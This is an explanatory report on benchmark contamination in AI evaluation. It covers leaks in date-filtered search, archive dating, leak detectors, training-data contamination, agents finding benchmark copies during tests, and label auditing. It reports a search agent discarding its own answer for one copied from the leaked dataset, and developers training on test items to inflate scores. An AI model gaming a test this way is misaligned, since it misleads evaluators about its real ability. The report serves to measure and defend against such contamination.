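To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes/no questions using different sets of the Google pages. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

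| Pages the model saw | Pages per question | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| No later information | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

Strong leaks cut the model's mean score from about 0.24 to about 0.11, where lower is better. The median probability it gave the true outcome rose from about 68% to 88%. Pages with no later information did not help, so anyone who compared the model's forecasts with and without an ordinary date-filtered search could have mistaken leaks for research skill. The model did slightly worse with only the pages scored 4 than with the pages scored 3 and 4 together. The researchers think the extra pages helped it interpret the answer correctly, but with 93 questions the difference could be due to chance.

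The drop is larger than a typical test would show, for two reasons. The researchers chose the 93 questions because each had at least one page that revealed the answer, which was true of only 41% of questions overall. If the other 59% gained nothing from leaks, the average over a whole test would fall from 0.24 to about 0.19. The model also saw the leaking pages on their own, whereas in a real test those pages would be mixed with dozens of others.

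The same model scored the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread a page the same way in both steps, as the researchers acknowledge. The model also had the outcome when it scored the pages, so it may have mistaken some old pages for leaks because they happened to point to the correct outcome. A forecaster who sees only those pages would do well without any information from the future, because the pages were selected using the outcome.

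Date-filtered search is still not safe. A fall of 0.05 would be enough to reorder closely matched forecasters. Leaks also help some models more than others, because a model that searches more thoroughly will find more of them.

### Rankings shaped by later events

A page with a correct date and unchanged text can still leak later information if the search engine ranks it by what people care about now. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020. Articles on American politics ranked highly, including one about how the Electoral College works, although the date became famous only after the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had heard of before the pandemic.

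They also searched for two dates, again restricting results to before 2022. "October 7" returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, although Hamas did not attack Israel on that date until 2023. "June 18" returned mostly neutral results and nothing about the Battle of Waterloo, which took place on that date.

These examples suggest a leak, but nobody can confirm it by rerunning Google as it was in 2019. Paleka and colleagues call this kind of leak a strong hypothesis. If they are right, a search for a small software firm, limited to pages from 2024, might rank an article about its future buyer near the top. A filter that checks pages one at a time would let that article through.

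The remedy is to rank pages with a method that contains no knowledge from after the cutoff, such as counting the words a page shares with the query or using an embedding model trained before that date. The search results may be worse, but a forecaster working at the time would not have had today's ranking either.

### Frozen copies

A saved copy of a web page can't contain anything written later. For *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) therefore dated 17.4 million articles from Common Crawl, an organisation that stores copies of web pages. They treated the time Common Crawl saved each article as the date it became available, because the articles' own dates ranged from 1995 to 2029. They then checked 10,000 retrieved articles and found none saved after its question's cutoff.

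Dating a frozen copy of a page by its declared date is riskier than using the date it was crawled. Suppose a newspaper publishes an article on 3 March, adds news of a takeover on 9 March, and Common Crawl saves the page on 10 March. If the builder dates the copy 3 March, a model can read about the takeover six days early. Using 10 March prevents this, though the model then gets the original report a week late, which is a much smaller problem.

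Ye and colleagues accepted some of this risk. Their 18.8 million news articles also come from Common Crawl. They dated 58.6% of the articles by declared publication date, 28.3% by declared date of last change, and 13.1% by when the article was saved. They stopped asking for forecasts two days before each event closed, and used a model to check the 15 most relevant articles for each event for leaked outcomes. That check and another for sufficient evidence removed 148 of 378 evaluation events. The model was not given the outcome while checking, which avoids one weakness of El Lahib's method, but it could still have missed leaks further down the search results.

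Their design has the advantage that anyone can replay it. Each event has a fixed series of forecast dates, and anyone can test a model released next year on the same questions with the same articles. The search program removes articles dated after the forecast date, ranks the rest, and checks the date again when the model opens an article. It ranks articles with an embedding model from 2025, and the evaluation events began in March 2026 or later, so the ranking can't reflect how the events turned out.

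Freezing the pages but not their ranking prevents only some leaks. El Lahib and colleagues describe an earlier FutureSearch benchmark that ranked pages using live Google results but returned only copies saved before the outcome. FutureSearch acknowledged that the ranking might still reflect later events.

If the takeover builder starts work in 2026, they can't go back and save pages from January 2025, so they must rely on what an archive happened to keep. News archives have gaps. Chandak and colleagues note that Reuters and the Associated Press no longer let Common Crawl copy their articles. A regional trade paper may be missing too, which would make small companies harder to forecast than they were at the time.

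For extra protection against leaks, Chandak and colleagues gave their forecasters only articles from at least a month before each question's outcome date. The articles still improved accuracy by 9–18%. But the gap works only if the outcome date is right. If a newspaper reports in April on a deal that closed in February, a question written from that report may carry an April date, and an article from early March could give the answer. For their final test, the researchers therefore had a model search for the earliest date each answer could have been known. They kept only the 64% of questions whose answers became known after May 2025.

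### Leak detectors and their misses

If the builder has to use live search, a model can read each result and remove any that contain later information. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) measured how well this works. The system searched with Brave Search's date filter, and Gemini 3 Flash then decided which results to drop. The system also blocked pages where a model could look up the outcome, such as the question's own page on a betting site. Afterwards, a different model, Grok 4.1 Fast, judged all 2,272 results again.

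| | Detector kept | Detector dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Second model found no leak | 1,354 | 577 |
| Second model found a leak | 21 | 320 |

The second model labelled 341 results, or 15%, as containing later information despite Brave's date filter. The detector flagged 320 of them, a recall of 94%. Only 1.5% of the results it kept were leaks.

A forecaster reads many results for each question, so even a low error rate per result can expose many questions. At least one leak remained for 14 of the 76 questions (18%) on which the system had searched the web. If leaks were spread at random, an error rate of 1.5% would be expected to expose around a quarter of the questions with about 18 results per question, and more than three-quarters with 100 results per question, as in El Lahib's study. Some of those leaks would be weak, and Murphy did not measure how much the leaks improved the forecasts.

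The detector also dropped 30% of the clean results. One was a page about the typical June weather in Dijon, which mentioned June 2025 without reporting anything that had happened then. Pages that discuss future dates are often useful for forecasting, so this kind of mistake may make the test harder than the original task. The second model also made mistakes, such as flagging a page about Ethiopia because of a link to a later report, although the page itself contained no later information. No person checked the verdicts, so a leak that both models missed would count as clean.

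Removing a page can distort the evidence even when the detector is right. Suppose an article from 2024 reported that merger talks had collapsed, and the newspaper later added that the deal had gone through. A forecaster in January 2025 would have read the original report and probably lowered the odds of a takeover. If the detector removes the page, the tested model doesn't receive this misleading evidence and may score better than it should. Paleka and colleagues point out this problem, which an archived copy of the original article would solve.

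Frozen copies dated by when they were saved are therefore the better basis, with a detector as a second check. El Lahib and colleagues also recommend frozen copies, although they did not test them. The surest protection is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the answer. With that method, the takeover builder would have had to run the models in January 2025 and wait a year for the results, and could not have given the same test to models released later.

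## Answers that reach the tested model after construction

Even if the finished takeover dataset has a correct label for each of its 600 companies, those labels can still reach the models it is meant to test. The builder may send them to a model developer, a developer may train on a published copy, or a model may find a published copy while searching the web during the test.

### Labels sent to a model's developer

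When a web labeller runs on another company's servers, that company receives each question and its model returns the label, so its records may hold both before the dataset is finished. The search provider receives the queries. Grading open-ended answers with a hosted model also discloses the labels, because the model needs them to check the answers. A program on the evaluator's own computer can score yes/no answers, so running that test discloses only the questions.

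The provider's terms largely determine whether any of this ends up in training data. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research that had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 between late 2022 and October 2023. At that time, OpenAI's terms let it train on text entered on ChatGPT's website unless users opted out, but not on data sent through its API. Of 212 relevant papers, 90 had used the website. Together they exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets, and several included the labels.

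These figures measure what OpenAI could have used, and nobody outside the company knows what it actually used. They may be too high, because the researchers assumed a paper used the whole dataset unless it mentioned taking a sample. Most of the 90 papers date from before the API for ChatGPT's models opened in March 2023.

Terms differ between products and change over time, so a builder should read the current terms for every hosted model and search service in the pipeline, including any model used only for grading. Running an open model on the builder's own machines avoids the problem, except that search queries still go to an outside service.

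### Published items in training data

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways a public dataset's items can enter training data: crawlers copy the dataset's files, blog posts and teaching materials work through the questions, and fine-tuning collections include similar questions. Some developers also train on test items deliberately to raise their models' scores. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, found that some filters meant to select good training text increased the share of leaked test items, perhaps because exam questions resemble good educational writing.

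The amount of leakage varies greatly between benchmarks. Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025), in *LessLeak-Bench*, searched the published training data of StarCoder, an open programming model, for items from 83 software-engineering benchmarks. A program flagged 6,643 similar pairs, and two people checked each one. On average, 4.8% of items had leaked in Python benchmarks, 2.8% in Java and 0.7% in C or C++. But the training data contained all of QuixBugs and about 11% of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of fixing real software faults. The search relied on shared wording, so it probably missed most semantic duplicates.

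On APPS, a set of programming problems, one StarCoder model solved leaked problems at 4.9 times the rate of unleaked problems. Memorization may not explain the whole gap, since the problems that people copy most often may also be easier.

A single copy of a test in the training data may barely raise a model's score. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on web text containing zero to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Scores barely moved with up to ten copies, then jumped to near the maximum at about 100. The gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised text without learning any mathematics. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and the largest one tested had 344 million parameters, a tiny fraction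 of the size of leading models.

Far fewer copies are enough to raise scores if they come late in training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on general examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for a version trained on a similar number of clean examples. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) found a larger effect in *When Benchmarks Leak*, where a model fine-tuned on three copies of leaked MMLU questions answered 89% of them correctly, compared with 45% for a clean version. The gain was just as large when the wording differed between training and test. MMLU is multiple-choice, so a model only has to remember which option is right, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues' models had to reproduce whole solutions.

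### Recalling outcomes instead of predicting them

A forecasting dataset can fail even if no model ever trains on it, because a model can learn the outcomes from news reports in its training data. A model's knowledge cutoff is roughly the date its training data ends. A model with a cutoff in mid-2026 may have trained on reports of takeovers that happened in 2025. If it is asked whether another firm would acquire a company by 1 January 2026, it can recall the sale, even if every later web page is hidden from it.

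Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tried to estimate how common this is. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for 568 yes/no questions from Metaculus whose outcomes became known between 2019 and 2025. Spiro flagged 154 questions (27.1%) as likely leaked because all three models gave the true outcome a probability above 95%.

But a model can be confident and correct without remembering the outcome. It doesn't need a leaked answer to say "no" when asked whether a small software firm will be the world's most valuable company within a year. Suppose only 10% of the questions had leaked and all three models recalled those outcomes. If 19% of the remaining questions were this easy, the rule would flag 27% of all questions, and almost two-thirds of those flags would be wrong.

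The human forecasts suggest that many of the flagged questions were easy. Metaculus users made their predictions before the outcomes were known, so they could not have remembered the answers. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.084 on all the questions and 0.100 without the flagged ones, which implies a score of about 0.04 on the flagged questions.

The rule can also miss leaks, because a question passes as clean if two models recall the outcome and the third does not. The share that leaked could therefore be higher or lower than 27%.

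### Finding the test during the test

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, first described what happens when a model with web access finds the test it is taking. They ran three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the agents retrieved a copy of the dataset from Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, then replaced it with the one in the dataset.

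When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Even a fall of 15 percentage points on 3% of the questions would lower the overall score by only about half a point. However, their detector recognised only certain Hugging Face addresses, so it missed copies on other sites.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for three levels of leak:

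- **Benchmark metadata.** The search results include an address that points to a benchmark or to a site that often hosts such questions. A program finds these by matching addresses against a list of patterns.
- **Question context.** A page the agent opens contains the question's wording or the passage it came from, but not the answer. A program measures the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question, as a fraction of the question's length.
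- **Explicit answer.** The page contains both the question and its answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, makes this judgement.

On the Medbullets benchmark, the answer detector had 100% precision and 83% recall when compared with human annotations. It flagged only ten cases there, which implies that it missed about two, so its true recall could easily be much lower or higher. On MedQA, where people checked only the flagged cases, its precision was 95%.

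The main experiment tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open search agent, on six sets of medical questions. The table gives the agent's accuracy and the share of questions with each kind of leak.

| Benchmark | Questions | Metadata leak | Answer leak | Accuracy, no metadata leak | Accuracy, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 32% | 2.7% | 92.8% | 91.3% |
| MMLU, medical | 544 | 30% | 7.7% | 94.2% | 94.9% |
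| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74% | 24.3% | 90.2% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 41% | 0.9% | 37.6% | 40.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical | 149 | 48% | 2.0% | 20.8% | 24.8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 32% | 3.0% | 74.4% | 76.2% |

MedMCQA's questions come from Indian medical entrance exams and appear on many revision sites, and the agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of them. Newer benchmarks had fewer leaked answers, but all six had some.

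Wang and colleagues report that leaks inflated scores by up to four percentage points. That figure matches the gap between the last two columns for Humanity's Last Exam, but this gap is poor evidence of inflation. The agent found an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, so explicit answers can have added at most two points to the score. With so few questions, the difference in scores between questions with and without a metadata leak could also be due to chance. Comparing the same columns for MedMCQA, where answers leaked most often, would suggest that leaks lowered the score by almost three points.

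The comparison works only if the two groups of questions are equally difficult, as the researchers assume, but there are reasons to doubt this. An agent searches longer when a question is hard, which gives it more chances to come across a leaked copy. But the most widely copied questions may be standard ones that models already know, which would make them easier.

Finding an answer also doesn't help a model on questions it would have got right anyway. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It got 99 right with search and 97 without.

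### Running the same questions again

A fairer method compares accuracy on the same questions with and without access to benchmark material. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five open agents on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. It identified the questions on which an agent had come across benchmark material, then measured accuracy on them again with those sources blocked.

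| Agent | Questions affected | Their accuracy, unblocked | Their accuracy, blocked | Fall in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 0.5 points |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.1 points |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 5.1 points |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 2.7 points |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 0.6 points |

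The inflation was small for most of the agents, but large enough for Agents-A1 to change its ranking. Agents-A1 scored 63.4% before the correction, ahead of Pang and colleagues' own model at 61.6%, and 58.3% afterwards. Pang and colleagues had an interest in that result, but it is hard to dismiss because Agents-A1's score fell so much on the affected questions.

Blocking a site can also change which other pages an agent finds. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, avoided this by adding the leaked answers themselves. They gave three models 135 questions about Wikipedia articles and varied only one added sentence in the source material. In one version the sentence stated the correct answer, and in another it stated a wrong answer of the same type and similar length. Accuracy was 19 to 26 points higher with the correct answer, depending on the model. Neither question difficulty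 nor the presence of an extra sentence can explain that gap, but it includes any accuracy lost to the wrong answer as well as any gained from the correct one.

The planted answers also hid a difference between models. A larger Qwen model scored 5.0 points higher than a smaller one on the clean version, but 0.6 points lower when both could read the correct answer. A leak can therefore raise every model's score and still make the models look about equal.

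### Searching to confirm a remembered answer

A model may also remember a likely answer from training and use its search tool only to check it, even though the test is supposed to measure how well it finds information. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested models on BrowseComp without any tools, and they answered between 20% and 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. Four attempts give a model more chances to guess, but Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp without searching.

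When the models had a search tool, more than half of their queries contained a name or idea that they had come up with themselves rather than found in an earlier search result. The researchers then took a fixed collection of documents, removed every one that supported the right answer, and let the models search the rest. Average accuracy over four attempts was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% for the same models without search.

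The paper concludes that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses. The queries support this, but the fall in accuracy has another possible cause. Many of the remaining documents were close to the topic but misleading, and they could have led a model to give a wrong answer when it would otherwise have answered correctly from memory.

The researchers had people write 335 new questions to test searching without help from memory. Each depended on an obscure fact published in the previous 90 days, such as a sports result or a software flaw. Reviewers rejected a question if they could find the necessary facts in older pages, or if any of three people solved it within half an hour. Every model scored below 2% without tools. When given tools, the models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and their ranking changed. Both sets took people about as much effort, which suggests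 that the new questions were not simply harder.

### Why dropping suspected items is not enough

An evaluator who suspects a leak may want to delete the affected items and recalculate the score. Chai and colleagues show why this leaves some of the inflation in place. Let c be the share of items that leaked, m the share of leaked items that the detector misses, and w the share of clean items that it wrongly flags. If the model's accuracy is p on clean items and q on leaked ones, its score after the deletion is

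((1 − c)(1 − w)p + cmq) / ((1 − c)(1 − w) + cm).

In their experiments, a detector based on how predictable the model found a text missed about 14% of leaked items when it was allowed to flag 10% of clean ones. Suppose a model is right on 50% of clean items and 90% of leaked ones. The formula gives these scores:

| Share of items that leaked | Score with all items | Score after deletion |
|---|---|---|
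| 10% | 54.0% | 50.7% |
| 30% | 62.0% | 52.5% |
| 70% | 78.0% | 60.7% |

Chai and colleagues treat these results as a case against deletion, but with this detector, deleting flagged items removes most of the inflation when few items have leaked. The more serious weakness is that the formula assumes the clean and leaked items left after deletion are typical of all the clean and leaked items in the original set. That assumption fails if the detector tends to flag easy questions.

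A rule like Spiro's makes this worse because it flags only correct answers, so a model's confident mistakes stay in the dataset. Suppose no answers leaked, and a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, 200 of them with very high confidence. Deleting those 200 leaves 500 correct answers out of 800, and the score falls from 70% to 62.5%. In Spiro's data, Gemini's Brier score worsened from 0.182 to 0.248 after the deletion, about the same as answering 50% every time. The new score probably makes Gemini look worse than it is.

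Deleting leaked items also makes models harder to compare. If the evaluator deletes a different set of items for each model, the models have taken different tests. Deleting every item that leaked to any model avoids this but may leave few items, mostly obscure ones. When a model finds answers through search, it is better to keep all the questions and rerun the affected ones with the source blocked. This doesn't work when a model has memorised the answers, and the evaluator then usually needs new questions.

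### What each defence stops

| Defence | What it stops | What it does not stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Training on public copies, and finding them by search | Disclosure to companies whose hosted models take the test | Outsiders can't inspect the items or repeat the test |
| Encrypted answers | Crawlers and search agents reading labels in the released file | Readable copies elsewhere, and answers that are public facts | Evaluators have to manage the keys |
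| Marker strings | Accidental training, if developers filter for the marker | Deliberate training, unmarked copies, and search | Almost nothing |
| Blocked sites | Retrieval from known hosts | Copies on other sites, and memorised answers | Some useful pages disappear too |
| Logged searches | Nothing directly, but an auditor can find the affected questions | Memorised answers | Storage and checking time |
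| Fresh questions | Memorised answers and existing copies | Copies made after release | New human work for every edition |

Private test sets offer the strongest protection for a fixed set of questions, but *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) warns that they raise concerns about transparency and reproducibility. This is a serious drawback for a model-labelled dataset, because outsiders can't find the wrong labels. A builder could publish a random part of the set for inspection and keep the rest private.

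Encrypting the answers is a compromise that lets anyone read the questions but only people with the key read the answers. *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis* (2025) credits this approach to Jacovi and colleagues (2023). *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) calls for going further and releasing datasets in a form that models can be tested on but cannot learn from.

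A marker string is a unique piece of text that a builder places in every file of a dataset. Developers can search for it and remove the files before training, and a model that reproduces it has probably trained on them. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that this method depends on developers' cooperation. Han and colleagues also found many copies of datasets on Hugging Face without the original marker. Markers are still worth adding because they take almost no effort and most developers don't want to train on a test by accident.

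Han and colleagues recommend combining several search filters with checks of what the agents retrieved, because no list of blocked sites is complete. Those checks need full logs, but Wang and colleagues note that commercial research agents often return only a summary and a list of addresses, which makes leaks hard to detect. Publishing the logs can spread the questions and answers, so sharing the logs only with auditors may be safer. The frozen collections of pages that prevent leaks of later news would also keep out copies of the test, if the builder checks the collection for copies first.

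*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, reports the argument that only new questions about events after a model's training offer a lasting solution. But such questions don't stay new. LiveBrowseComp's questions are public, and later models will have trained on the facts behind them. A builder who replaces the questions regularly also has to check that each edition is about as hard as the last, or a change in scores will mean little.

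The best way to protect the answers depends on where they can be found. The answer to a puzzle that an expert wrote for Humanity's Last Exam may exist only in the dataset, so hiding the labels protects it well. But the labels in the takeover dataset are public facts, and encrypting them would not remove the news reports from a model's training data. To test a model trained on data from 2026, the builder needs a new set of companies and a later date.

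## Auditing a curated dataset and correcting its scores

An auditor of the takeover dataset may want to find wrong labels for the builder to fix, or to estimate how many there are. To find them, the auditor should start with the items most likely to be wrong. Estimating their number requires a random sample, because the error rate among suspicious items is a poor guide to the rate among the rest.

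### Flags from disagreeing models

A simple way to find suspicious items is to look for questions where several models agree on an answer that differs from the label. In their audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, Berriche and colleagues flagged a question if at least half of the models that gave a readable answer chose the same one and it differed from the label. Using ten models, they flagged 1,140 of 48,662 questions.

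GPT-5.4 then looked up 998 of the flagged questions in authoritative sources, such as official databases of software vulnerabilities. It could answer "uncertain" if the evidence was insufficient.

| Verdict | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong, models' answer right | 238 | 23.8% |
| Label right, so a false alarm | 653 | 65.4% |
| Label and models' answer both wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

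One of the 238 questions asked for the total length of a data packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of content. The label was 60 bytes, but the correct answer is 52.

The 23.8% is the precision of the flags, not the benchmarks' error rate, because the researchers checked only questions the models had flagged. The 238 confirmed errors are 0.5% of all the questions, whereas a 23.8% error rate would mean about 11,600 wrong labels. The true rate is probably higher than 0.5%, since 142 flags remain unchecked and some wrong labels were never flagged, but this method can't measure how much higher.

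Two people independently checked 50 of GPT-5.4's verdicts and, after resolving their disagreements, confirmed 46. Two were wrong, and the cited evidence was not enough to decide the other two. GPT-5.4 was also one of the ten models whose answers produced the flags, so it may sometimes have confirmed its own error. Some verdicts are debatable. For one vulnerability, the official record contains two conflicting severity assessments, and GPT-5.4 chose the one that didn't match the label.

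An auditor with limited time can start with the labels that models most confidently disagree with. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, using four datasets that ask whether one text is factually consistent with another. They averaged the probabilities that four models gave under four prompts. Wherever this ensemble disagreed with the label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing either answer. When the ensemble was more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong.

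| Dataset | Labels the ensemble disputed | Labels found wrong | Precision of the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The figures of 6% to 21% are shares of all the sampled labels, so they describe the datasets as a whole, unlike the 23.8%. They are minimums because the researchers accepted every label that the ensemble agreed with, and so could not find errors that the ensemble shared with the original labels.

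This procedure could only raise the ensemble's measured accuracy, because there were only two possible answers and every correction replaced the label with the ensemble's answer. The accuracy of GPT-4, one of the ensemble's members, rose from 73% to 83%, while a small model trained for the task fell from second place to eighth out of nine. The reviewers judged the examples blind, so much of this change is probably real. A fairer comparison would also have rechecked a sample of the labels the ensemble accepted.

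### Item response theory

Counting votes gives a weak model as much say as a strong one. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates each model's ability and each item's difficulty together. In its basic form, the chance that a model with ability θ matches the label is

σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here b is the item's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. A fuller version adds a floor c, for lucky guesses, and a ceiling d, which is the chance that even an extremely able model matches the label:

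c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

Strong models do better than weak ones on hard items with correct labels, but often do worse on items with wrong labels because they find the true answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* uses this difference to find labelling errors. It fits an item response curve to each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flags the item if the second curve fits better. It then ranks the flagged items for review by the difference in fit.

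The study used 114 models' answers to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. After removing items that were uninformative for the fit, it flagged 874 of the remaining 19,164. Having people review so many items was impractical, so GPT-5.4 read other models' arguments for and against each label and gave a verdict. It judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or to have no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Of the 200 most suspicious items, leaving out those GPT-5.4 considered a matter of opinion, 95% were mislabelled.

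There are so many unflagged items that a 3% fault rate amounts to about 550 faulty ones, compared with about 710 among the flagged items. Flagging therefore caught only a little over half of the faulty items that GPT-5.4 found.

A simpler method, which ranks items by how many of the ten strongest models gave an answer that differs from the label, was almost as good, with 91.5% precision in the top 200. Item response theory also needs many models: its precision among the 100 most suspicious items fell from 98% with all 114 models to 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. With seven models, the simpler method reached 75%, so a builder with answers from only a few models would gain little from using item response theory.

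Known labelling errors can also help detect leaks. One model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched the reference label on 78% of the items flagged as mislabelled, while similar models matched it on 38%. It may have been trained on the benchmarks' labels, or it may follow the same flawed rules as the people and programs that produced those labels.

### Faults that are not wrong labels

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses three correlation statistics to find faulty questions. If a benchmark measures one ability, models that get one question right should tend to do well on the others, so a question with negative correlations is suspicious. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. The highest share they found faulty in any benchmark was 84%.

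The researchers also tested the statistics on 997 GSM8K questions, 88 of which human reviewers had already marked as invalid. Each statistic flagged a different group of invalid questions, and none flagged them all. Many of the questions at the top of each ranking were invalid, but checking further down soon yielded few more.

Many of the faults were in the grading program, which might, for example, accept "4" but reject "$4.00". Of the first 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 were invalid. Of those, 93% had grading faults, and only about one had a wrong reference label. A model can find such faults quickly by comparing the question, the label and several models' answers. OpenAI's o1 did this with 98% precision. Fixing GSM8K's faults moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-last place to second.

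Tests of AI agents have more parts that can fail, including instructions, software environments and scoring scripts. *BenchGuard*, the system in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), has models compare these parts with one another. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar system on 168 benchmarks and reported serious issues in more than a quarter of the tasks. Dropping the flagged tasks raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%. Dropping difficult but sound tasks would also raise scores, so this rise doesn't prove that the flagged tasks were faulty.

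### Relabelling by hand

People can check every item in a small dataset, as experts did for Humanity's Last Exam in HLE-Verified. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked every item in parts of two datasets that pair English sentences with formulas in first-order logic, a formal language for stating facts and rules. Two reviewers with training in logic each examined half of the items, then checked the other's half. For 9.1% of FOLIO items and 7% of MALLS items, they disagreed about whether the formula was correct, and they discussed these items until they agreed.

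Auditors found wrong formulas in 117 of 275 FOLIO items (42.5%) and 42 of 100 MALLS items (42%). GPT-4 had written the MALLS formulas, and the dataset's builders had described the audited part as human-checked. In the MALLS sample, 51% of the sentences were ambiguous, so a model could give a defensible formula and still be marked wrong.

Three models' accuracy rose by 11 to 23 percentage points with the corrected formulas. The models also received a corrected list of the symbols to use, which may explain part of the gain.

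Brunello and colleagues then tested whether a model could help choose which items people should review first. When people started with the items the model marked as wrong, they could bring FOLIO to 90% accuracy after reviewing fewer than 20% of the items. In random order, they would have to review over 76%. But raising accuracy from 57.5% to 90% means correcting 32.5% of the formulas, which is more than the reviewers would read. A model must therefore have supplied some of the corrections without human review, which could bring back self-bias if the same model is later evaluated on the dataset.

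### Errors that every model shares

Suppose the web labeller made 100 errors in the 2,340 takeover labels. In 60 cases it answered "no" because only a trade paper had reported the sale, and the other 40 errors were random. The audit models have not seen the trade papers either, so they also answer "no" in those 60 cases. Checking where the models disagree with the labels might flag 36 of the 40 random errors, but none of the 60 systematic ones. Fixing those 36 would make the dataset look cleaner, but it would still favour models that miss the same sales as the labeller.

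Item response theory has the same limitation. The 2026 audit set aside 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer, because they provide no information about ability. In most cases that answer matched the label. The researchers inspected the 27 items on which every model rejected the label, but any error shared by the label and all the models would be among the other items.

These methods also don't flag items whose labels have leaked, because the leak helps models agree with the label. They can't find items that a filter wrongly dropped either.

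Some checks don't depend on language models' judgments. Each FOLIO item also has a label for whether its conclusion is true, false or unknown. Brunello and colleagues used a logic program, Z3, to derive the answer from the original formulas, and its result differed from the label 18% of the time. In the takeover dataset, a program could compare the labels with ownership records in company registers. Where no such check exists, someone has to examine items that no model flagged.

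### Drawing an audit sample

An audit sample can reveal all of these errors if it also includes items that the pipeline rejected. In the takeover example, each of the 10,000 candidates ended up in one of five groups, and the auditor draws a random sample from each group.

| Group | Companies | What the reviewers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by the language-model filter | 7,400 | Did the company belong in the dataset? |
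| Removed as a near-duplicate | 200 | Is it really the same firm as the one kept? |
| No label found | 60 | Can a person find the answer? |
| Dropped by the difficulty screen | 1,740 | Is the label right? |
| Released | 600 | Does the company belong, is the label right, and does the description reveal it? |

Suppose the reviewers check 300 of the 7,400 companies that the filter rejected and find that eight belonged in the dataset. That suggests about 200 wrongly rejected companies, with a 95% range of roughly 100 to 380. If the filter correctly kept about 1,800 companies, its recall is about 90%, with a corresponding range of 82% to 95%.

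To combine the groups, the auditor weights each group's error rate by its size:

overall rate = Σ (Nₕ / N) pₕ,

where Nₕ is the number of items in group h, N is the total number, and pₕ is the error rate in that group's sample.

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2025), fourteen experts reviewed 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. More than 9% of the sampled questions were faulty, and in virology 57% were. After weighting the results by the number of questions in each subject, the researchers estimated that 6.49% of the full test was faulty.

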